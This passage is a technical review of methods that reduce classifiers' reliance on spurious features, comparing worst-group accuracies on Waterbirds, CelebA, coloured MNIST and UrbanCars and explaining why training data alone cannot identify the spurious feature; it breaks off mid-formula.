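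A small number of labels may be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, about 120 images, JTT reached 86.9%. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. The paper's caption places this drop on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. On CelebA, JTT reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the set, or 993 photographs. A random sample of that size would contain about nine blond men, so each one shifts the group's measured accuracy by 11 points, and the good result may be partly luck. Using fewer labels also reduces only the annotation work, because someone still has to know that sex is the attribute to label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how well such methods work with the wrong groups or with none.

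### Choosing settings by class accuracy

The simplest replacement for group labels is the class labels, which every classification dataset has. Zheng and colleagues reran JTT and AFR and chose the settings by the accuracy of the worst class. On Waterbirds, this lowered the results only slightly, to 84.2% for JTT and 89.0% for AFR. On CelebA, JTT fell to 52.3% and AFR to 68.7%. The make-up of the validation sets probably explains the difference. In the Waterbirds set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so a model that relies on the background does badly on the whole class. In CelebA, women make up 94% of the blond class, so accuracy on that class can be high even when the model does badly on blond men.

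BAM uses a related rule: it stops training when the classes' validation accuracies are closest together. The BAM paper proves that if no two group accuracies differ by more than ε, then class accuracies differ by no more than ε on average. However, classes can have equal accuracy even when groups do not. If a model is right on 95% of the blond women in the CelebA test set and 50% of the blond men, its accuracy on the blond class is 92%. If it is also right on 92% of everyone else, the two classes have the same accuracy, although accuracy on blond women and blond men differs by 45 points. The rule still did quite well for BAM, which reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.2% with group labels. On CelebA it reached 80.1%, compared with 83.5%.

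### EVaLS, NeuronTune and NSF

Three newer methods replace the labelled validation set with an assumption about how spurious features appear inside a trained network. The next section explains why some such assumption is unavoidable. All three methods start with a normally trained model, freeze most of it and train a new last layer.

**EVaLS**, from *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024), randomly splits the validation set in half. From one half, it takes the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest loss in each class, and retrains the last layer on them. The high-loss examples should come mostly from the minority group and the low-loss examples from the majority.

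They use the other half to choose k and the remaining settings. An existing algorithm, EIIL, searches for a way to divide these examples into two parts such that the model's outputs relate to the labels as differently as possible in each. Splitting both parts by class gives four "environments" in a two-class task. EVaLS keeps the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment:

$$\max_{\text{settings}}\ \min_{e}\ \mathrm{Acc}(e)$$

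The rule assumes that the environments differ in their share of the minority group. This requires the trained model's outputs to partly separate the groups, as they should if the model relies on the spurious feature. Ghaznavi and colleagues measured the difference in minority share between the two environments of a class. It averaged 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with spurious correlations. It was 0.8 points on the minority class of CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and they did not apply EVaLS to that dataset. Measuring the difference required group labels, so someone without them would not know whether the assumption holds.

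EVaLS reached 88.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 85.3% on that of CelebA. When Ghaznavi and colleagues chose the settings with real group labels instead, the scores were 89.4% and 84.6%, so the inferred environments worked about as well. They can work better than labels that cover the wrong feature. In another experiment, each image had two spurious features, the style of a small picture and its colour, and the researchers treated only style as known. EVaLS without any labels did better on the combined groups than the version that chose its settings with the style labels.

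**NeuronTune.** Zheng and colleagues look at the separate numbers, or dimensions, that the last layer receives. For each class y and dimension i, they compare the typical activation on misclassified examples with that on correctly classified ones:

$$\delta_i^y = \mathrm{median}(\text{misclassified}) - \mathrm{median}(\text{correct})$$

Suppose one dimension responds to land. Among waterbirds its median is 1.5 on the misclassified images and 0.2 on the correct ones, so δ is 1.3. Another dimension responds to webbed feet and has medians of 0.6 and 1.4, so δ is −0.8. NeuronTune sets every dimension with a positive δ to zero and retrains the last layer on batches with equal numbers from each class. It then repeats both steps. On CelebA, multiplying the unwanted dimensions by 0.2 instead of zero gave no improvement, since the last layer can undo the change with larger weights.

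To choose among the resulting models, Zheng and colleagues add up the absolute values of δ over all dimensions and classes and keep the model with the highest total, which they call the spuriousness fitness score. δ relies on the assumption that the spurious feature usually causes the model's errors. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model in which the spurious feature agrees with the label in more than three quarters of the examples. Their main support for the selection score is that it worked in their experiments. The layers below the last one are frozen, so the activations never change, and the score can change only when the model misclassifies different examples. It could therefore be unreliable when a class has few errors left.

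NeuronTune reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA. It needs held-out data because a network makes few informative mistakes on examples it has memorised. When Zheng and colleagues computed δ on the training set instead of the validation set, the scores fell to 78.0% and 58.5%. When they also trained the last layer on half of the validation set, the CelebA score rose to 87.3%, close to the 88.9% that Group DRO reaches with full labels.

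**NSF.** *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the third method, neutralizing spurious features. The method has the simplest selection rule, which is to keep the model from the last epoch. Instead of using labels, it assumes that the spurious feature shifts the activations more than the core feature does.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (Ba, y). The label y is 1 or −1, and so is the spurious feature a, which agrees with y in a share ρ of the examples. The number B is its strength. With ρ = 0.95 and B = 2, the average waterbird (y = 1) is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1), which is closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird. In general, a minority example is closer to the wrong class whenever

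$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

so these distances reveal the minority group. NSF averages the two groups of waterbirds separately, which gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and takes the midpoint, (0, 1). The background has cancelled out. It then learns to rescale each dimension so that all waterbirds move towards this midpoint, and it trains a new last layer on equal numbers from the two groups it found.

If the inequality fails, every example lies closer to its own class, and NSF finds no minority group. Li and colleagues accept that the method may not suit weaker biases. A weak spurious feature can still do harm, and without group labels it is hard to tell a weak feature from none.

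NSF reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. The paper's heat maps give some reason for caution about the CelebA result. They highlight the hair for the original model and the face for the corrected one, and Li and colleagues list hair colour as the bias that NSF found. But hair colour is what the model is supposed to predict, and a face is a good clue to sex.

The next table gives published worst-group accuracies in per cent, with the AFR and BAM rows as Zheng and colleagues quote them.

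| Method | Group labels used before testing | Rule for choosing settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation | Worst group | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| JTT | Validation | Worst group | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| AFR | Validation | Worst group | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| BAM | None | Smallest gap between classes | 89.1 | 80.1 |
| EVaLS | None | Worst inferred environment | 88.4 | 85.3 |
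| NeuronTune | None | Spuriousness fitness score | 92.2 | 83.1 |
| NSF | None | Last epoch | 91.1 | 84.3 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | Worst group | 91.4 | 88.9 |

The NSF paper lists JTT and AFR as methods that use no validation group labels, but according to their own papers, both use them. NSF's lead over them is therefore more impressive than the paper claims. On Waterbirds, the methods without labels match Group DRO, though with the help of a balanced validation set. On CelebA, they score about 4 to 9 points below Group DRO, and the test set has only 180 blond men, too few to rank EVaLS, NeuronTune and NSF.

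All of these scores come from test sets with group labels. Using such labels, the researchers could see that their selection rules worked, and Ghaznavi and colleagues could exclude the datasets that didn't suit their rule. Someone with a new dataset without group labels could run any of these methods but couldn't check whether it had helped.

### The spurious feature can remain in the representation

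Worst-group accuracy describes one finished classifier and does not show whether the network's representation, the activations that the last layer receives, still contains the spurious feature. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this on CelebA with a smaller network, a ResNet-18. They froze each trained network, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on the ordinary, skewed training data. They also trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the frozen activations. In a separate test, they continued training the whole network in the ordinary way for 30 epochs. All columns except the last give worst-group accuracy in per cent.

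| Training method | Original classifier | New last layer | 30 more epochs | Accuracy at predicting sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 93.2 |
| JTT | 81.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 93.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 40.7 | 42.6 | 92.5 |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0 | 64.1 | 44.4 | 72.2 |

Networks trained with JTT and Group DRO did no better than ordinarily trained networks once each was given a new last layer, and their representations contained as much information about sex. When Deng and colleagues trained the new last layer on data with equal numbers from each group, worst-group accuracy was about 79% to 84% for all the networks they tested. The frozen activations could therefore support either a good classifier or a biased one, depending heavily on the data used to train the last layer.

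Deng and colleagues caution that these results do not prove that the original Group DRO classifier used sex, because a classifier can ignore information that its representation contains.

The last row of the table shows their attempt to change the representation itself by adding a training penalty that pulls the average activations of men and women within each hair-colour class together. The penalty needs sex labels on the training examples, so it can't be used where those labels are missing. It made the network more resistant to a skewed last layer, but sex remained partly predictable. The classifier for sex was right on 72% of the test photographs, compared with 61% for always guessing "female". Most of the benefit disappeared after 30 more epochs of ordinary training.

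AFR and EVaLS change only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, so their correction may be lost when someone reuses the network and trains a new last layer. Deng and colleagues did not test either method, but they tested the older method, which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 42.2% when they trained a new last layer on the skewed data.

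## Coloured digits: why training data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

Two situations with different spurious features can produce exactly the same training data. Any method that uses only inputs and class labels, such as EVaLS, NeuronTune or NSF, therefore has to rely on some assumption about spurious features. The standard demonstration uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits.

### The task and its environments

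In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built the task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labelled each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour usually agreed with the final label. Colour is the spurious feature, and shape is the core feature, which matches the final label 75% of the time.

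Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. Arjovsky and colleagues call each such source of data an environment. In practice, an environment might be a country, a year or a type of camera. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference suggests that grass is spurious, since a cow's shape should be an equally good clue in both countries.

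Their training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation Φ of the image for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. For common loss functions, this means that the expected label Y, given the representation, is the same in any two environments:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e_1] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e_2]$$

Of the two features, only shape satisfies this condition. On a test set where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, a model trained the ordinary way classified 17.1% of the images correctly, and one trained with IRM classified 66.9% correctly. A model using shape alone could reach at most 75%.

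Researchers usually shuffle their data, which discards the information about environments that IRM needs. The creators of MNIST, for example, deliberately mixed images from different writers, so nobody can use the dataset to see which features were stable from one writer to the next. Splitting shuffled data at random doesn't recover the environments, because both halves have the same mix.

### Two worlds with the same training data

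*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes two worlds that cannot be told apart after the shuffling. World A is the task above. In world B, colour is the core feature and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape is spurious and matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In each environment, shape and colour are independent once the label is known. The table shows what 10,000 images would look like, with 5,000 from each environment.

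| What matches the label | A, first | A, second | A, pooled | B, first | B, second | B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 3,000 | 3,375 | **6,375** | 2,975 | 3,400 | **6,375** |
| Shape only | 750 | 375 | **1,125** | 525 | 600 | **1,125** |
| Colour only | 1,000 | 1,125 | **2,125** | 1,275 | 850 | **2,125** |
| Neither | 250 | 125 | **375** | 225 | 150 | **375** |

The two pooled columns are identical, so a training method that receives only the pooled data will produce the same model in both worlds, apart from chance variation in training. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time in new data. A model that uses shape will then be right 75% of the time in world A and 10% in world B, while a model that uses colour will be right 10% of the time in world A and 85% in world B.

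Neither more images nor a validation set from the same pool would help, because the proportions would stay the same. With the environment labels, we can identify the spurious feature as the one whose match rate changes between environments.

### The theorem and its proof

Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If pooled data come from a process with a core feature v, a spurious feature s and a label y, another process can always generate the same pooled data with a different core feature that includes at least part of s.

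The proof starts from the fact that a joint probability can be factorised in more than one order:

$$P(v,s,y) = P(v)\,P(y\mid v)\,P(s\mid y,v) = P(s)\,P(y\mid s)\,P(v\mid y,s)$$

The first version describes the original process, in which the core feature determines the label up to some noise. The second describes a process in which the spurious feature does so. To show that such a process exists, the proof builds it:

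1. Draw s from its distribution in the pool.
2. Draw a random number η between 0 and 1 and use it to pick the label with the right probabilities given s. In the digit example, if the colour is the one that goes with label 1, the label is 0 when η is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise.
3. Pick v in the same way, using a second random number and the distribution of v given y and s.

The result has the same joint distribution as the original data, but the label now depends directly on colour. If the core feature has several parts, the proof swaps only one of them with the spurious feature.

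The theorem holds even if the alternative process is implausible. Anyone who knows how the digits were made can dismiss world B at once, but that knowledge doesn't come from the training data.

### Environment inference

EVaLS splits examples using the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), which was designed to recover environments from pooled training data. EIIL takes a reference model, usually one trained in the ordinary way, and searches for the split where the relationship between the model's outputs and the labels differs most between the two parts. It then passes the two parts to IRM or Group DRO as environments.

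If the reference model relies entirely on colour, the most extreme division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the pool above, these environments have 8,500 and 1,500 images. Shape matches the label in 75% of each (6,375 and 1,125 images), while colour matches it in all of the first and none of the second. IRM therefore learns to use shape, because its relationship to the label is stable across the two environments.

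In world A this is the right answer. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, against 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. EIIL can do better than IRM with the original environments because the environments it infers differ more. Colour matches the label for every example in one and for none in the other, compared with 80% and 90% of examples in the original two.

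World B has the same pool, so the same steps lead to shape again, but there shape is spurious. If the reference model relied on shape instead, the result would be reversed, with colour matching the label in 85% of both environments. The feature EIIL treats as spurious therefore depends on the reference model. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee "requires a priori knowledge" of either the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it.

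They also tested the dependence by changing the share of flipped labels. When more than 20% were flipped, colour predicted the label better than shape did, ordinary training relied on colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. When fewer than 10% were flipped, shape was the better predictor, ordinary training did well, and EIIL failed. A reference model they programmed to use colour worked at every noise level, but writing it required knowing that colour was the spurious feature.

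Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as the structures of molecules. They propose to avoid it by assuming that the same feature, core or spurious, predicts the label better in every environment. They write that this assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to, because worlds A and B both satisfy it, with colour the stronger clue in all four environments. The method that Chen and colleagues build on this assumption also uses an assistant model that has to be sensitive to the spurious feature, much like EIIL's reference model.

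### The experiment with the roles reversed

Lin and colleagues built world B as a real dataset, with colour as the core feature, and ran the same methods on both versions. One of them was learning from failure (LfF), which Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning from Failure*. It trains two networks at once. The first concentrates on examples it already finds easy, which should make it rely on the spurious feature. The second gives each example the weight

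$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where ℓ_B is the first network's loss on the example and ℓ_D the second's. Examples that only the first network gets wrong therefore count most.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on test sets where the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Environments given | World A (shape is core) | World B (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|---|
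| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the core feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Only IRM, which had the true environments, did well in both worlds. EIIL scored far below the 50% expected from guessing in world B, where applying it would have made a model with no serious fault much worse. This could not have been predicted from the training scores, which were nearly the same in both worlds. Ordinary training reached 86.4% on the training data in world A and 86.3% in world B, and LfF reached 76.7% and 76.6%.

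However, IRM can fail even with true environments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) studied a version in which shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour 80% or 75%. The ideal form of IRM finds shape, but the simplified form used in practice does not. When colour matched the label only 10% of the time, the simplified form had a squared loss of 0.38, worse than the 0.28 of ordinary training.

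### When time, place or other information helps

Many datasets have no environment labels but do record when or where each example was collected. Lin and colleagues designed their method, ZIN, to use such auxiliary information, Z. A function ρ(Z) divides the data into K environments, and the method trains it together with the representation Φ and the classifier ω:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\bigr]$$

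R is the loss on all the data, R_k is the part of that loss from environment k, and ω_k is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. The sum is a penalty weighted by λ. If Φ contains a feature whose relation to the label changes between environments, the separate classifiers have lower loss than the shared one, and the penalty grows. Training adjusts ρ to find the division of the data that makes the penalty largest, and adjusts the shared model to keep the penalty small.

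ZIN identifies the core features under two main conditions. In both, H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains about the label once X is known:

1. For every division ρ, H(Y | X_core, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_core). Once the core features are known, Z adds nothing about the label.
2. For each spurious feature, some division ρ makes H(Y | X_spurious, ρ(Z)) smaller than H(Y | X_spurious) by at least a fixed amount. The feature's relation to the label has to change with Z.

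Suppose the images in the two-world example have dates and the first environment is the earlier one. In world A, colour becomes more reliable over time while the reliability of shape stays at 75%. In world B, the reliability of shape changes over time while that of colour stays at 85%. The date meets both conditions in either world and can be used to distinguish the two worlds.

Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN needs both conditions. ZIN discards core features if the first fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. The first condition also rules out using the label or an example's position in the dataset as Z, because ZIN could then split the examples by label and make every feature look unstable. EIIL breaks this condition because it assigns each example to an environment separately.

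In a test on satellite data, models trained on other continents had to classify land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to the first condition, since climate is itself a clue to what grows somewhere. On CelebA, they trained models to detect smiling, with sex as the spurious feature. With one other attribute as Z, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training, but it rose to 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on sex reached 75.0%. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which may break the first condition because smiling lifts the cheeks.

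Judging whether Z is suitable requires knowledge of the task. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions, and the first condition does refer to the core features, which the method is supposed to find.

The environments also have to differ enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a linear model that if the spurious correlation is the same in every environment, no amount of data will identify the core feature, even with environment labels. When the correlation varies, the data needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the correlation varies, so halving γ quadruples the data needed. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

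### Are spurious features simpler?

Shape and colour are symmetrical in the two-world table, but colour is much easier for a neural network to learn. Nam and colleagues argue that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. They used a ten-digit version of the task in which 99% of the training images had the colour paired with their digit. Networks trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When colour was the target and the digit was spurious, accuracy was 99.97%.

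Learning from Failure (LfF) also found that models learn a harmful spurious feature first. The loss on images with the usual colour fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on the others rose at first and fell only later. Early mistakes should therefore reveal the minority group, and Just Train Twice relies on the same idea. When 99.5% of the images had the usual colour, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4%.

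*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) states the assumption as a formula for a simple linear model. If β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, the spurious feature dominates early training when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

The spurious feature has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, and five times as strong at α = 0.6.

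This assumption gives a reason to prefer world A to world B, and it probably holds for photographs of birds or cows. It fails when the core feature is the simple one. A classifier that sorts ripe from unripe fruit should use colour, even if shape also predicts ripeness because one variety happened to be picked later. Even if ordinary training does well in such cases, someone without group labels doesn't know which case they are in, and the results from world B show that an unnecessary correction can do a lot of damage.

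Spurious features can also be complicated. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, added watermarks to coloured digits, drawn from a separate set of random patterns for each environment. The watermarks predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Marty and colleagues model the choice between features as a trade-off. With N training examples, the network favours the solution p with the lowest total of

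$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the complexity of the solution in bits and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because its predictions are imperfect. Suppose that using shape costs 1,000 bits plus 0.3 per example, and using watermarks costs 10,000 bits plus 0.1 per example (the figures are invented). Shape wins until N reaches 9,000/0.2 = 45,000, and watermarks win after that. The trained networks behaved in this way, relying on shape at moderate sizes and switching to the watermark as the data grew. A method that looks for the spurious feature among the first things a network learns would find the wrong feature here.

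Even when the spurious feature is simpler, the network may not learn the two features in separate stages. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that the assumption of separate stages is generally incorrect, and gives an example where debiasing methods that depend on it fail completely.

The order in which a model learns features can also depend on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of digits and varied its brightness. With stochastic gradient descent, a common training algorithm, the digit dominated when the pixel was faint, and the pixel did when it was bright. With Muon, a newer algorithm, the model learned both features at the same time.

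## Car images with two spurious features: when a language model names the bias

Training data alone cannot identify the spurious feature, so finding it requires outside knowledge. A language model is one possible source, since its training text links camels with deserts and waterbirds with water. Researchers give the model the class names and ask which irrelevant features are likely to appear with them. Correcting for the features it named helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but did worse than no correction on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two spurious features.

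### UrbanCars and the whac-a-mole effect

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting a car onto a background and adding a second object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. The background is a city scene or a country road, and the second object is street furniture (such as a fire hydrant or stop sign) or a farm animal. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of each other.

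| Background | Object | Share of training set | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 380 |
| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 380 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 20 |

With two classes, this makes eight groups. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 500 images each for the validation and test sets. Both sets are balanced, so each group has about 62 test images.

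Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these images and measured how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when one or both features conflicted with the class. In each row, the drop is relative to that method's accuracy on the training mix of groups.

| Training method | Features with group labels | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Both (model selection only) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
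| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one of the two spurious features, it reduced the network's reliance on that feature but increased its reliance on the other. Li and colleagues call this the whac-a-mole effect.

Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. After one epoch of ordinary training, the network's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice relies on the first model's mistakes, so its result depended on when that model stopped training. Stopping after one epoch cut the background drop to 8.1 points and raised the object drop to 13.3. Stopping after two raised the background drop to 23.3 points and cut the object drop to 5.3.

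In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with a linear model, which adds up the evidence from each feature. As an invented example, suppose the car contributes 2 points, the background 3 and the object 2.5. A feature that conflicts with the class has its points subtracted, and the classifier is right when the total is above zero.

| Group | Total | Total without the background |
|---|---|---|
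| Both match | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background conflicts | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Object conflicts | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both conflict | −3.5 | −0.5 |

When only the object conflicts with the car's class, the background outweighs it, so removing the background makes the classifier get that group wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a spurious feature can harm individual groups but can never lower worst-group accuracy. The Group DRO results fit this, since the drop for images where both features conflict shrank even with labels for only one feature.

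### How RoboShot and PRISM use a language model

Both methods can be applied to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings, which are vectors in a shared space. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird" and picking the closest prompt.

Adila, Shin and colleagues introduced RoboShot in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023). For Waterbirds, they asked a language model for "the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds". If the answer is "water background" and "land background", RoboShot subtracts one text embedding from the other to get a direction, then removes that direction from the image embedding. This is the directional ablation used in steering, except that the direction comes from text instead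 of labelled images. RoboShot also asks for the true differences between the classes, such as beak length, and strengthens the corresponding directions.

In a small example from Adila and colleagues, the first coordinate of an embedding is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for landbirds and negative for waterbirds. An image of a landbird on water is at (0.7, 0.3), the waterbird prompt is at (0.4, −0.6) and the landbird prompt is at (−0.4, 0.6). The dot product of the image with each prompt gives a score of 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so CLIP gets it wrong. If the language model's answer gives the slightly inaccurate spurious direction (0.9, 0.1), removing that direction from the image embedding moves it to about (−0.02, 0.22) and raises the landbird score to 0.14. More of the spurious feature remains when the direction is less accurate.

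Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, ask a language model for a list of potential biases and then for scene descriptions that combine every class with every listed attribute. PRISM uses these descriptions to learn a linear map of the embedding space. Training pulls together descriptions of the same class with different attributes, and pushes apart descriptions of different classes with the same attribute. The map then applies to image embeddings too, on the assumption that images and text share the same biases. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, skips the training and removes the attribute directions outright. If the columns of A are the embeddings of the attributes, the map is

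$$P = I - A\,(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

PRISM raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 36.4% to 84.2% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 84.0% on CelebA. The CelebA result depended on the language model. The best score came with GPT-4o. With Llama 3.2, accuracy was 58.9%, well below the uncorrected 72.8%.

With *FairerCLIP* (2024), a person names the attribute instead. The method learns to transform the image and text embeddings so that they depend as little as possible on that attribute but still depend on the class.

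### What happened when the true attributes were supplied

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested these methods on UrbanCars with the same frozen CLIP model. They classified the corrected embeddings by comparing them with class prompts and, separately, with a linear classifier trained on the 8,000 training images. They also replaced the language model's proposals with an expert's description of the two real spurious features, leaving the rest of PRISM unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, defined here as the lower of the accuracies on the two groups in which both features conflict with the class.

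| Method | Class prompts | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| RoboShot | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| PRISM | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, true attributes | 30.7 | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| FairerCLIP | 58.1 | 8.1 |

With a trained classifier, every correction worsened performance on the worst group, even when PRISM had the true attributes. The group has only 62 images, but the differences among 38.7% (24 images), 17.7% (11) and 3.2% (2) are too large to be due to chance.

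PRISM is designed for class prompts, and its results with them are more favorable. Using the true attributes raised accuracy from 1.6% to 30.7%. The undebiased linear classifier still did better, but it was trained on 8,000 labelled images, while PRISM used none. Training a new classifier on skewed data may also undo part of a correction, as it did for the networks that Deng and colleagues tested on CelebA.

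### Two separate failures

The first failure occurs when the language model names the biases. Supplying the true attributes raised PRISM's score with a trained classifier by 14.5 points, so the language model's proposals must have been inadequate. Mertia and colleagues explain that language models learn which things occur together in the world, but the second correlation in UrbanCars comes from pasting objects into images.

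That explanation is plausible but unproven. The images are artificial composites, but fire hydrants are found in cities and cows in the countryside, so a language model could conceivably guess this correlation. Mertia and colleagues don't list what their language model proposed. A correlation with no counterpart in the world, such as a hospital's metal token on an X-ray, would be a harder test.

Alavi's results suggest that a language model does better when it has evidence from the data. In Alavi's method, a vision-language model captions two sets of images: those the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and those it classifies most confidently. A language model turns the differences between the two sets of captions into hypotheses, and the method tests each one by editing images and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. On UrbanCars, the confirmed hypotheses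 included both the background and the object.

Correcting the classifier was harder than naming the features. Alavi raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1% by swapping backgrounds and objects with the benchmark's own tools. Most datasets would allow only edits made by an image generator, and with those the worst-group accuracy reached 72.0%. Across the datasets with known backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other.

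The second failure is in removing the bias, since even with the true attributes, PRISM scored 21 points below the linear classifier without debiasing. Mertia and colleagues say a likely reason is that the two spurious directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 after leaving out the part that both share with the class. They argue that removing one direction leaves part of the other behind, and the classifier shifts to relying on what is left.

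The geometry supports this only when a method removes only one of the two directions. If their cosine similarity is 0.58, removing the first leaves $\sqrt{1-0.58^2}$, or 81%, of the length of the second. But the expert named both features, and PRISM-mini's formula removes every combination of the listed directions, however much they overlap. PRISM-mini still reached only 21.0%, so something else must be involved, at least for that method. The image embeddings may contain the background in directions that the text prompts miss.

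Another possibility is that the removal also destroys information about the car. Mertia and colleagues suggest this in their introduction, and *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about methods that represent the class and the spurious feature in one shared space. The risk seems high here because the classes are called "urban" and "country". However, the 0.58 is the overlap between the two spurious directions, so it doesn't measure how much either overlaps with the class. Training a classifier on corrected embeddings from a balanced set of images would help test whether the information about the car is lost. If that classifier also did badly, it would be.

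### Pushing apart similar images of different classes

Mertia and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need anyone to name the spurious feature. It starts with pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar CLIP embeddings. An urban car and a country car on similar city streets might form such a pair. Mertia and colleagues call a pair from different classes "bias-sharing" if the two images have the same value of a spurious feature.

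Two images from different classes share a type of background when exactly one of them has the unusual background for its class, which happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. The same is true of objects, so 1 − 0.905² = 18.1% of pairs would be bias-sharing by chance, meaning that they share at least one of the two. Among the pairs above the similarity threshold, 94.8% were bias-sharing.

| What the two images share | All 16 million cross-class pairs | The 986 selected pairs |
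|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |

The method then learns a matrix W that transforms the embeddings. It also uses a second set of pairs, Q, which belong to the same class but look very different. If P is the set of similar cross-class pairs and s_ij is the cosine similarity of images i and j after the transformation, training minimises

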